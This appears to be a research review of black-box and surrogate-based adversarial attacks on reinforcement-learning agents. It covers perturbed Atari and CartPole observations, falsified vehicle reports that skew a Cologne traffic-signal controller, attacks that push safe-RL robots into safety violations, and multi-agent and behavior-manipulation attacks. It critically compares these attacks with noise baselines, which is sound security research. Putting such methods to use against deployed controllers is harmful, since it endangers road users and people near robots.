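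Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to anticipate unsafe behavior rather than attack the agents. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on up to 50,000 recorded steps of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They counted a prediction as correct only if the whole sequence of actions was right. One of the agents was MuZero, which plans by simulating future moves. From the current state and action, the transformer correctly predicted all of MuZero's next five actions about 40% of the time, or about 83% per action if errors are independent. With MuZero's internal plans as an extra input, it predicted all five correctly 87% of the time, but an outside observer would not have those plans.

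High accuracy can also be easy to achieve. A rule that repeats the last action may predict many victims' actions well, but Zhao and colleagues report no such rule for comparison. The Atari emulator and a DQN that has stopped exploring are both deterministic, so separately recorded episodes can be very similar. The researchers reset the random seed for every episode, but it is unclear how much this varied the games.

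### More wrong moves for about the same score

Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of perturbation. Gaussian noise uses no information about the victim, while the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent use the surrogate's gradient. They measured each perturbation by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so that they could compare perturbations of equal size. They attacked CartPole agents trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN. For Space Invaders and Pong, they report scores for DQN victims.

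In CartPole, the gradient-based perturbations changed the victim's action more often than noise with the same norm, whichever algorithm had trained the victim, so the surrogate had learned something about how the victims respond. On scores, however, Zhao and colleagues conclude that "Nothing significantly outperforms random jamming." Noise lowered the scores about as much as the gradient-based perturbations did, both in CartPole and in the two Atari games. In the Atari games, this held even when the attacker aimed at a randomly chosen one of the next ten actions.

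Small perturbations were enough to make the victim fail. Pong required an L2 norm of only 0.8, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over an 84 by 84 pixel frame, these norms correspond to changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

This result weakens much of the evidence for surrogate attacks. An attacker can add noise without recording the victim or training anything, so a surrogate is useful only if the attack built with it lowers the victim's score more than noise of the same size does. The 2017 policy induction attack, Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole transfers and Chen and colleagues' Pong transfers all lack that comparison.

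An attack can cause more wrong moves without lowering the score much further, partly because scores have a floor. The CartPole surrogate needs 50 steps of history before the attack can start, so the victim normally collects 50 points first. If the victim then pushed at random, which would reverse about half its pushes, it would last roughly another 20 steps, compared with about 10 if the attacker reversed nearly every push. Reversing twice as many pushes would thus lower the score only from about 70 to about 60. Very small perturbations do little harm because they reverse only close decisions, and the victim can correct the mistake on its next push. The number of reversals therefore makes a large difference only at intermediate perturbation budgets.

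These attacks are also designed only to make the victim choose something other than its preferred action, and many of the alternatives do little harm. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' white-box tests on the Walker2d robot, changing the action as much as possible did hardly more harm than noise.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks weakened as an episode went on. They suspect that the surrogate predicts poorly in situations missing from the recordings, the same problem that makes a clone's errors compound when it acts on its own. A good CartPole player rarely lets the pole lean by 8 degrees, so the recordings contain few examples of how the victim reacts when it does. The first successful perturbations may cause such a lean. The surrogate's gradient may then be little better than a guess, just when one more wrong push could end the episode. Noise doesn't rely on a model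 of the victim, so it doesn't weaken for this reason. A surrogate that takes the episode's history as input has a further handicap, because that history now includes moves the victim would not have made in normal play.

The experiment can't rule out that the surrogate gives the attacker a modest advantage, because results varied widely over the 20 runs behind each average, depending on the state in which the attack began. Measuring perturbation size by the L2 norm also favors Gaussian noise, which changes a few pixels in each frame by nearly four times as much as a gradient-sign perturbation with the same norm. If the budget limited the change to any single pixel, the noise would have to be weaker.

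### Other comparisons with noise

Zhao and colleagues apply the same criticism to earlier attacks, partly because their own results resembled those of Huang and colleagues. But attacks that use the victim's gradients can be far stronger than noise. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on a Pong agent, and only noise of up to 0.05 severely degraded its play. The gradient-sign attack succeeded with changes of 0.001 to 0.005.

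*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar gap for A2C agents in four games. The table shows average rewards, with the last column giving their range across six gradient-based attacks that have access to the victim.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Gradient-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 156 to 437 |
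| Pong | 0.008 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 109 to 183 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 to 586 |

The direction of a perturbation matters when the attacker can compute it accurately. Zhao and colleagues' surrogate may have failed to find the harmful directions. Their victims may also have been so sensitive to noise that a better direction could add little. Their Pong agent failed at changes of about 0.01 per pixel, whereas random noise of 0.008 did not reduce the A2C agent's performance.

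Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that Atari agents are sensitive to noise because Atari frames have none of the noise or variation in lighting of natural images, so an agent can overfit to clean frames. They trained their victims with noise before attacking them, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the damage from attacks built with their clones. This is the best evidence that a surrogate trained only on recordings can produce attacks that do more damage than noise. However, the clones learned from what works out to about five million recorded steps, and the perturbations covered all four frames in the victim's input.

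*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested robot policies that had learned from demonstrations. Perturbations made on one type of policy usually harmed another type more than random perturbations did, especially in harder tasks. The policies were trained for the same task, so the results support transfer in general but not attacks that copy a particular victim.

An experiment needs noise as a control, even if noise is easier to detect than a gradient-based perturbation of the same size. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) rules noise out as a trivial attack that is easy to detect, but it is not obvious why noise should be easier to detect. Andam and colleagues make the control stricter by trying five kinds of noise, including random signs at the full budget and noise that drifts over time, and reporting whichever does the most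 harm at each budget.

### Changing an action several steps later

Because the surrogate can predict the victim's next ten actions, the attacker can also target a later action. Zhao and colleagues perturb a single observation, leave all later ones unchanged, and measure how often the victim's action changes at a chosen later step. They call this a time-bomb attack and argue that one brief disturbance is harder to detect than constant interference.

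The surrogate was trained on a DQN victim and used against A2C and Rainbow agents, so the perturbations had to transfer to agents it had not learned to copy. At ε = 0.3, the attack worked better against A2C than against Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With ε above 0.7, it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every agent in both games.

These budgets are very large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn the whole frame a uniform gray, and 0.7 lets the attacker choose the picture almost freely. Even 0.3 is about 30 times the change per pixel that made the Pong agent fail, although that attack kept perturbing frame after frame.

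The success rate is also hard to interpret. Any disturbance that alters the victim's next move can change the rest of the game, and ten steps later the victim may act differently simply because the ball is somewhere else. If a Pong victim chose among its six actions with equal probability, and independently in the disturbed and undisturbed games, its actions would differ 83% of the time. Real agents don't choose that way, but general disruption could still account for much of a 70% success rate. The attack allows the victim to misbehave from the next step on, although the name "time bomb" suggests that it behaves normally until the chosen moment.

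The surrogate's gradient also may not point in a useful direction. The surrogate learned from clean play how the current frame relates to later actions. If the ball really is higher, for example, the paddle will probably be moving up several steps later. Given a false frame, the surrogate therefore predicts what the victim would do if that frame were true. But a false frame doesn't move the ball, and the next clean frame shows the victim where the ball is. A victim that stacks four frames keeps the false one for three more steps. After that, the perturbation can influence the victim only through the moves it has already caused.

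Zhao and colleagues present their attack as a general version of the "enchanting attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which steers a victim toward a chosen state. In that attack, the attacker uses a separate model to predict the frames that would follow different actions, and plans a sequence of actions that leads to the target. The attacker then perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first planned action, and plans again from the resulting state. Replanning makes up for perturbations that fail, but the attacker needs the victim's weights and has to keep altering observations. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that, over long periods, it is still hard to predict future states and actions accurately or to force the victim to follow a plan.

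### A transformer that generates the perturbations

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* also uses a sequence model, but to produce perturbations rather than predict actions. Its transformer takes in windows of 5, 10 and 20 recent steps and outputs the next perturbation. The researchers train it on records of attacks against a stand-in for the victim, and favor perturbations that did more harm than expected in a given state. This addresses a weakness of the gradient attacks Zhao and colleagues used, which treat all wrong actions alike.

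In Breakout, a DQN victim averaged 356 points without an attack. When the attacker had the victim's weights, the gradient-sign attack reduced the score to 34 and the transformer's attack reduced it to 7. When the attacker had only a stand-in, the scores were 118 and 28, so the transformer's attack did much more damage after transfer than the gradient-sign attack. However, the attacker trains the stand-in in the victim's environment, which Zhao and colleagues' attacker cannot do. The Breakout comparison includes eight other attacks but not random noise, so it doesn't show how much damage noise of the same size would have done.

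## A traffic-signal controller copied from one approach road

Saleh and colleagues studied an attacker with an unusually narrow view of a traffic-signal controller. The attacker sees only the traffic on one of the four roads into an intersection and the signal phase the controller chooses. The researchers compared their surrogate attack with random false reports and with a fixed rule that needs no surrogate. The fixed rule did at least as much damage as the surrogate attack.

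### The controller and its reports

The intersection is in Cologne and comes from RESCO, a standard set of traffic-control tasks. Saleh and colleagues ran it in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Each of the four approach roads has two incoming lanes under signal control. Every ten seconds the controller picks one of eight phases, each giving a green light to movements that don't conflict. If the phase changes, the lights are yellow for the first three seconds.

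The victim is a PPO agent with 16 inputs, two for each of the eight lanes: the number of vehicles in the queue, divided by 40, and the first vehicle's waiting time, divided by 200 seconds. The reward for each interval is the drop in total queue length plus the drop in total waiting time, scaled the same way. The agent trained for 100,000 steps, after which its weights stayed fixed. Without an attack, the average waiting time was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a controller that follows a fixed timetable.

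The controller gets its inputs from messages that vehicles send to roadside equipment, so false messages can change those inputs. The attacker controls the combined report for one road, perhaps through a compromised device that sends the road's totals or a transmitter that sends messages for several nonexistent vehicles. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one vehicle with one valid digital identity could pass for ten.

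### What the attacker records and changes

The attacker knows only the queue and waiting time for each lane on its own road, which make up four of the victim's 16 inputs. It fills in zeros for the other 12. It also records the phase at each decision. The lights facing one road may not show which of the other movements have green, so Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the full phase.

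The researchers trained the surrogate by behavior cloning on data from two ordinary episodes, holding back part of the data for testing. They do not say how many decisions they recorded, but at one every ten seconds, an hour of traffic produces only 360.

The surrogate's fidelity of 79% is surprisingly high for a model with inputs from only one of the four roads. A surrogate that received all 16 inputs reached 99%. The controller changed phase at 82% of decisions, so always predicting a repeat of the last phase would be right only 18% of the time. The queue on the attacker's road probably helps. For example, a short queue suggests that the road has just had green and that another road is next. The paper does not report the accuracy of always predicting the most common phase, so it is hard to tell how much the four inputs contribute.

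To compute a false report, the attacker runs ten steps of projected gradient descent on the surrogate, raising

J = −log π̂(a | o + δ)

Here o is the attacker's partial view, δ is the false addition, and a is the phase the surrogate predicts from the honest report. Raising J makes the surrogate less likely to choose that phase. The limits on δ are:

- 0 ≤ δ ≤ ε for the two queue lengths on its own road
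- δ = 0 for every other input

The attacker can therefore invent vehicles on its own road but can't hide real ones or alter another road's report. An ε of 0.25 allows ten false vehicles per lane, or twenty across the road's two lanes. The researchers measured waiting times from the simulated traffic, not from the reports.

### A worse copy did nearly as much damage

The table gives the average waiting time under attack, with the standard deviation over eight runs with different random traffic.

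| What the surrogate sees | Fidelity | 10 false vehicles per lane | 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four roads | 0.99 | 16.7 ± 1.0 s | 26.7 ± 2.1 s |
| The attacker's road | 0.79 | 15.4 ± 0.4 s | 27.2 ± 1.0 s |

Saleh and colleagues then used 16 runs to test whether the two attacks were equivalent, meaning that their average effects differed by less than two seconds. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie within two seconds of zero. At ten vehicles, the partial-view attack caused 1.5 seconds less waiting than the full-view attack (interval 0.7 to 2.3 seconds less). At twenty, it caused 1.2 seconds more (interval 0.1 seconds less to 2.4 seconds more). Both intervals extend past two seconds, so the test did not show equivalence at either budget. The interval at ten vehicles also excludes zero, which suggests that the full view gave a real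 advantage there, though a small one compared with the ten or more seconds that either attack added to the average wait.

Nearly all of the added delay fell on the other three roads. At ten false vehicles per lane, their average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. (These figures cover only vehicles in the eight controlled lanes, whereas the overall average covers the whole simulated network.) The attacker's road had green 46% of the time before the attack and 66% during it. The controller also changed phase less often and lost less time to yellow lights, so the delay came from giving one road too much green rather than from frequent switching.

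The controller in these tests was unusually vulnerable. When Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers with different random seeds, the ten-vehicle attack raised the average wait from 5.4 ± 0.2 to 11.9 ± 1.3 seconds. The worst-affected of the five reached 13.3 seconds, below the 15.4 seconds of the controller they studied in detail. The attack works on more than one controller, but 15.4 seconds probably overstates its usual effect. In their list of limitations, Saleh and colleagues overlook this replication and describe all the results as coming from a single trained controller.

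The amount of traffic made less difference. The ten-vehicle attack added about eight to ten seconds to the average wait at every traffic level tested. With 20% fewer vehicles on the road, the wait rose from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds, and with 20% more, it rose from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds.

### A fixed rule did at least as well

To find out how much the surrogate contributed, Saleh and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the false report. The simplest was to add the maximum number of vehicles to both lanes at every decision, which requires no recordings and no knowledge of the controller. The last column below gives the average wait on the attacker's road, then on the other three, at ten false vehicles per lane.

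| Attack | Decisions attacked | 10 per lane | 20 per lane | Own road / other roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, projected gradient | 77% | 15.4 ± 0.4 s | 27.2 ± 1.0 s | 1.7 / 14.8 s |
| Surrogate, saliency method | 76% | 15.2 ± 0.3 s | 27.7 ± 2.9 s | 1.7 / 14.7 s |
| Always the maximum | 100% | 17.5 ± 2.2 s | 28.4 ± 3.6 s | 2.1 / 18.3 s |
| Random additions | 100% | 9.8 ± 0.3 s | 16.2 ± 2.0 s | 1.1 / 9.2 s |

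The fixed rule works because the limits leave the attacker few choices. The CartPole attacker had 16 patterns of plus and minus to choose from, but this one can change only two numbers, and can only raise them. A longer queue is also an obvious reason for a controller to give a road a green light. The gradient steps are large enough to reach the limit, so the surrogate mostly determines whether the attacker adds the full number of vehicles to both lanes, one lane or neither, whereas the fixed rule always adds it to both. This also explains why a surrogate with 79% fidelity did about as well as one with 99%.

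Even a perfect copy of the controller would have added almost nothing to the attack. In a separate set of ten runs with ten false vehicles per lane, the surrogate attack raised the average wait to 16.4 seconds, and a white-box attack, which used the victim's own gradients under the same limits, raised it to 17.0 seconds. The researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance. When they let the white-box attacker raise or lower any of the 16 inputs, the average wait reached 56.4 seconds. They conclude that the damage depends on which reports the attacker can falsify, and hardly at all on what the attacker knows about the controller.

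That conclusion may not extend to attackers who plan ahead. The gradient attacks push the controller away from its current choice without accounting for which alternative would cause the most delay over the next few minutes. An attacker could use a surrogate to simulate those minutes and choose false reports accordingly, but Saleh and colleagues did not test this.

Random additions had a much weaker effect than the surrogate attack here, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that noise lowered scores about as much as their surrogate attack. This difference may not show that the surrogate helps, because the random additions were probably also smaller. The paper does not describe how the researchers drew them, but if they drew each one evenly between zero and the limit, random additions with a limit of twenty averaged ten vehicles per lane. Those additions produced a wait of 16.2 seconds, close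 to the 15.4 seconds from the surrogate attack with a limit of ten. The number of false vehicles could therefore explain most of the gap. Saleh and colleagues instead attribute it to random additions spreading the budget rather than concentrating it.

Even at twenty false vehicles per lane, none of these attacks made the controller perform worse than the fixed timetable, which false reports cannot affect. The longest average wait in the table is 28.4 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for the timetable.

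### What the surrogate can still do

Saleh and colleagues see two remaining uses for the surrogate, which are choosing whom to delay and attacking less often. To choose whom to delay, the attacker changes the objective. The one described above moves the controller away from whatever phase it would have chosen. A selfish attacker instead raises

J = log Σ π̂(a | o + δ)

where the sum covers every phase that gives its own road green. The two objectives conflict when the controller is about to serve the attacker's road, since one pushes it toward a different phase and the other tries to keep green on that road. The fixed rule makes the same false report in either case.

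However, an attacker that can only add vehicles to its own road can do little to send the green light elsewhere. All four attacks in the table delayed the other roads far more than the attacker's own, and random additions left the attacker's road with the shortest wait, 1.1 seconds. The paper does not report results for the two objectives side by side, so it describes this kind of control but does not measure how much of it the attacker has. A surrogate should be more useful to an attacker who could also hide vehicles, because it would no longer be obvious whether each change should add or hide them.

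The evidence for attacking less often is better. The surrogate attack altered 77% of decisions and caused nearly as much delay as the rule that altered every decision. It probably makes no change when the surrogate already predicts green for the attacker's road. Extra vehicles there would make green more likely, so the gradient points toward a shorter queue, and the limits reset the change to zero.

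An attack that sends fewer false reports may still be easier to detect. An attack that switches on and off can make ten vehicles appear in a lane and vanish within seconds, whereas the fixed rule can keep the same ten in place. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking reports against how fast a queue can physically grow, which might catch the surrogate attack more often than it catches the fixed rule. They did not test either attack against a detector.

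Saleh and colleagues also tried a more selective attack, based on *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024). The original attack targets groups of learning controllers at several intersections. It injects a limited number of false observations at critical moments to do as much harm as possible, and it significantly reduced performance in simulation. Their version acted only when the surrogate's scores showed a close decision, which happened about 4% of the time, and the average wait stayed at 5.2 seconds. They note that the threshold would need adjusting for each intersection. A behavior clone may also identify close decisions poorly, since it is trained without the victim's action scores.

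### Copying other signal controllers

A surrogate may be more useful when the most damaging false report is harder to guess. Huang, Wong and colleagues attacked a controller called I-SIG in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020). I-SIG calculates its timing by optimization instead of learning it. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and the roadside equipment broadcasts the signal timing, so an attacker within radio range can record both without querying the controller.

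Huang, Wong and colleagues used a pair of decision trees as their surrogate. The trees predict how long each green will last by applying a series of tests, such as whether a queue exceeds nine vehicles. The researchers simulated 30 hours of traffic, which gave 2,206 timing decisions, and trained the trees on 80% of them. On the rest, the predictions for the first green phase were off by about half a second on average. When the surrogate ran the intersection, total delay was 1.5% higher than with I-SIG itself. This is a demanding test because the copy's errors affect the traffic it handles next.

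A decision tree has no useful gradient, so the attacker looks for the false report that changes the predicted timing the most. Total delay rose by 23% with up to ten false vehicles per attack, and by 19% with a single false vehicle that seemed to be approaching slowly. In a workshop version of the paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain that one vehicle was enough because I-SIG extends the green light to its maximum length to serve the last expected vehicle, even if that vehicle is far behind the rest.

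One slow vehicle could do almost as much harm as ten, which few outsiders would guess. Training the surrogate helped to find this weakness by showing that two inputs, the number of approaching vehicles and their arrival times, were enough to predict the timing. An earlier analysis that used I-SIG's source code had identified the same two inputs. But an attacker who already knows the weakness could report one slow vehicle every time, without using the surrogate. Neither version of the paper tests that rule or random false reports, so how much the surrogate adds to the delay is unknown.

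An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole network of signals also has to decide where to place the false vehicles. *A Semi-Black-Box Approach for Falsified Trajectory Injection Attack against Network Signal Control* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. According to Saleh and colleagues, the attack uses a surrogate to design false vehicle trajectories and injects them across the network. The attacker needs several transmitters and a view of more than one road, but does not need the victim's weights.

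The saliency attack in the table above is a simplified version of the one by Liu, Yu and colleagues. It did about as well as the projected-gradient attack, but the comparison is not very informative because the saliency method had only two inputs to choose from at the Cologne intersection. Saleh and colleagues tested a single intersection in simulation and did not determine whether coordination between signals would contain the disruption or spread it.

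Several attacks on signal control use no surrogate. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) added random errors to the vehicle counts that DQN controllers received at four simulated intersections in Minnesota. The controllers performed worse as the errors grew. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), a group of vehicles learns to coordinate false reports that shorten the group's travel time. Coordination worked better than having each vehicle lie for its own benefit, though the advantage shrank as the group grew.

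*Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* describes an attacker that uses reinforcement learning to choose which false data to send. The attacker invents one connected vehicle, which reports other vehicles its sensors have supposedly detected. A single false identity can therefore add many vehicles to the controller's count. Saleh and colleagues did not assume this was possible. The attack increased average delay by 62.5% against a learning-based controller.

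## Robot controllers and agent teams: surrogates against attacks that need none

At the Cologne intersection, a fixed rule did as much damage as an attack built on a surrogate. Researchers have also compared surrogate-based attacks on robots and teams of cooperating agents with alternatives such as random noise, attacks that use only observations, and attacks practiced on the victim itself.

### Inferring what a robot avoids

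*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* concerns agents that receive a safety cost as well as a reward. In one task, a simulated drone incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it leaves a corridor or breaks a speed limit. The agents are trained to maximize return while keeping the total cost below a set level. The attacker tries to raise the cost, regardless of the effect on the reward.

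The attacker does not know how the task defines the cost. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior, a working version of the task, and the task's reward. From these it trains three models:

- a constraint ĉ, which scores how unlike the recordings an observation looks
- a dynamics model f, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action
- a surrogate policy π̂, which learns to perform the task

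The constraint and the surrogate train together by a method called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In each of two rounds, the surrogate practices for 6,000 steps, and the constraint learns to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from the surrogate's practice. The surrogate receives the task reward, with a penalty of log(1 + ĉ) wherever the constraint's output ĉ is positive. If the surrogate can get more reward by flying fast but the demonstrator never flew fast, the demonstrator was probably avoiding high speed. This inference can fail because a clumsy surrogate also gets into harmless situations that a skilled demonstrator never encounters, and the constraint penalizes those too.

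In the main experiments, the demonstrations come from the victim, but the surrogate is not a clone of it. The constraint uses only observations, so nothing in the surrogate's training rewards it for choosing the victim's actions. The attacker uses the recorded actions only to train the dynamics model. The surrogate is also trained only briefly, for a total of 12,000 steps over two rounds, whereas Behzadan and Hsu trained their PPO2 agent for a million steps on CartPole.

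During the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximizes

ĉ( f( o, π̂(o + δ) ) )

The surrogate receives the false observation o + δ and picks an action. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from that action and the true observation o, and the constraint scores the prediction. The gradient is a product of three factors: how the score changes with the next observation, how the next observation changes with the action, and how the surrogate's action changes with what it observes. Robust Sarsa's gradient has a similar form, but its last factor comes from the victim's own network. Here the surrogate supplies that factor, so the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor any queries. After 25 small gradient steps, the attacker gives the resulting observation to the victim.

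### Safety violations in simulation

The researchers attacked a car and a drone on two tasks each. The Circle tasks penalize crossing a side boundary, and the Run tasks penalize leaving a corridor or speeding. Episodes last up to 300 steps, and each step adds a cost of at most 1. A fifth victim drove in the MetaDrive simulator, where episodes last up to 1,001 steps and each step above 10 km/h adds a cost of 1. The table shows the average cost per episode. Budgets are in each task's own units, so they aren't comparable between tasks.

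| Task | Budgets tested | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

A cost of 256 means the robot broke a safety rule in about 85% of the steps in a 300-step episode. In MetaDrive, the victim's return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest budget, so someone who monitored only the return could easily miss the attack. Total cost can also understate the damage, because episodes that end early leave less time for violations to add up. As the DroneCircle budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of steps with a violation rose from 9.2% to 26.4%, and the share of episodes that ended early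 rose from 4% to 94%.

The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of those, it also did more damage than two attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and cost. The next table compares average costs at a budget of 0.10. For the last column, the researchers kept the same constraint and dynamics model but used the victim's gradient instead of the surrogate's.

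| Task | Uniform noise | Surrogate's gradient | Victim's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

In CarCircle, the surrogate was almost as useful as the victim's own network. In DroneRun, attacks using the surrogate did only a quarter of the possible damage, about half as much as noise did. The constraint and dynamics model could be used to find a very harmful perturbation within the budget, but the surrogate responded to false observations too differently from the victim. A behavior clone might have done better, but the researchers did not try one, although the attacker already had 6,000 recorded steps for each of these victims, more than Behzadan and Hsu used in CartPole.

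Another experiment tested whether the demonstrations had to come from the victim. For 11 pairs of agents trained separately on the same task, the attack was built from one agent's demonstrations and used on the other. The median damage was 1.03 times that of an attack built from the victim's own demonstrations. This is less surprising given that the surrogate never learns the victim's actions. The attack beat noise in 25 of 33 combinations with another agent's demonstrations, but in only 19 of 33 with the victim's own. Its advantage over noise is therefore less reliable than it appeared in the main experiment, where it beat noise 12 times out of 15.

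### A test on a physical robot

The researchers also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. They compared the recovered constraint with the simpler objective of changing the action as much as possible. In the table, cost is the share of a 300-step drive in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track.

| Objective | Gradient from | Drives that left the track | Average cost |
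|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered constraint | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Change the action | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Recovered constraint | Victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Change the action | Victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| No attack | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |

Noise had no visible effect on this robot, so the surrogate made a large difference. The choice of objective mattered only when the attacker relied on the surrogate, possibly because perturbations lose strength when they transfer to the victim. An attacker with the victim's gradient can change the action so much that almost any change sends the robot off the track. A weaker change must be in a harmful direction to do that, and the constraint helps the attacker find one.

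However, the attack requires deep access to the robot. The policy receives 130 numbers, 128 of them from a network that compresses the camera image, and the attacker altered these numbers directly. An intruder with that access may also be able to copy the policy itself, which would make a surrogate unnecessary.

### Making teammates disagree

Cooperating agents depend on one another to see the same situation. Andam and colleagues designed two attacks that exploit this dependence without a surrogate. They compared these with a white-box attack, random noise, and an imitation attack, for which they trained a recurrent network on 5,000 recorded steps to predict the agents' actions.

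Their Misalign attack uses observations but not actions. A network f learns to predict what each agent sees from what its teammates see, by minimizing

J = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of agents, oᵢ is what agent i observes, and o₋ᵢ is what all the others observe. The attacker perturbs the observations to raise J, which makes them contradict one another. In the combat game StarCraft, for example, a team often wins by concentrating its fire on the weakest enemy. If false health readings make one enemy look weakest to some agents and another look weakest to the rest, the team splits its fire.

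The Hadamard attack uses no information about the victims. It gives each agent a different pattern of +ε and −ε, based on a matrix in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Four agents that each read four numbers could receive the patterns (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, +).

Andam and colleagues tested the attacks on 22 tasks, with six or seven budgets for each. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food together, and in Robotic Warehouse they deliver shelves.

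| Benchmark | Budgets | How the imitation attack compared |
|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging, 10 tasks | 0.1 to 0.75 | Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat it in 6 tasks |
| Robotic Warehouse, 6 tasks | 0.03 to 0.2 | Their attacks came close to it in 5 tasks |
| StarCraft, 6 tasks | 0.03 to 0.2 | Misalign beat it at many budgets in 5 tasks |

The imitation attack therefore had a clear advantage in only about a quarter of the tasks. It probably beat random noise in Robotic Warehouse, because the Hadamard attack consistently beat the most damaging noise there and the imitation attack was generally at least as strong as the Hadamard attack. In StarCraft, the Hadamard attack was hardly better than noise in three of the six games.

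In two StarCraft games, Misalign nearly matched the white-box attack, while the imitation attack did worse than Misalign at many budgets. The agents' own gradients could therefore do more damage than the clone's, which suggests that the clone was inaccurate. A longer recording might have helped the clone, since Inkawhich and colleagues had trained their Atari clones on about a thousand times as much data. Misalign needed only 1,000 recorded steps, and recordings of up to 100,000 steps did not consistently improve it.

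The attacker can also use Misalign's network to choose which agents to target. Agents whose observations are easy to predict from those of their teammates probably share the most information with the team. When Andam and colleagues aimed Hadamard patterns at those agents instead of randomly chosen ones, the team's return fell by a further 6 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark.

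### Practicing on the victim

An attacker who can run the victim repeatedly has less need for a copy. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, introduced the Behavior Imitation Attack, in which the attacker imitates the behavior it wants from the victim instead of the victim's own behavior. For example, the attacker might have recordings of a robot arm opening a window and want a victim trained to close the window to open it instead.

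The attacker trains a perturbing policy ν, which reads the true state s and chooses a false state ŝ within the budget. The victim's policy π then acts on ŝ. Together, the two behave like a single policy:

(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ_ŝ ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ)

A discriminator learns to distinguish this combined behavior from the recordings, as in GAIL, and ν earns more reward the better it fools the discriminator. Unlike in ordinary GAIL, the attacker can't adjust the whole policy, because part of it belongs to the victim. Yamabe and colleagues prove that the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. ν's action is to choose a false state, and the victim's response is a consequence of that action. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore train ν without the victim's gradients.

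In one version, the discriminator compares only successive states, so the attacker doesn't have to see the victim's actions. Yamabe and colleagues call this "no-box" access, which is misleading because the attacker still has to feed the victim false observations throughout training.

They tested the attack on ten robot-arm tasks, using 20 recorded episodes of the desired behavior and a budget of 0.3 on standardized readings. Using only four episodes worked almost as well. The table gives the average reward for the attacker's task in four of the ten cases, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

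| Attacker's task | Agent trained for it | Behavior Imitation Attack | Without seeing actions | One-step white-box attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 1,666 | 947 |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,336 | 3,123 | 531 | 391 |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 3,031 | 2,718 | 2,541 | 1,372 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 566 | 557 | 515 | 322 |

The white-box attack uses the victim's gradients to make each action match the one the attacker wants at that moment. The Behavior Imitation Attack did better in all ten tasks, so even a perfect copy of the victim would probably not have made this one-step attack competitive. At many moments, no false state within the budget produces the desired action. A perturbing policy can learn to steer the victim toward situations where it is easier to control, while the one-step attack chooses each perturbation without regard to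 later steps. No attack worked well when the attacker's task required behavior very different from the victim's, as when the task was to open the window.

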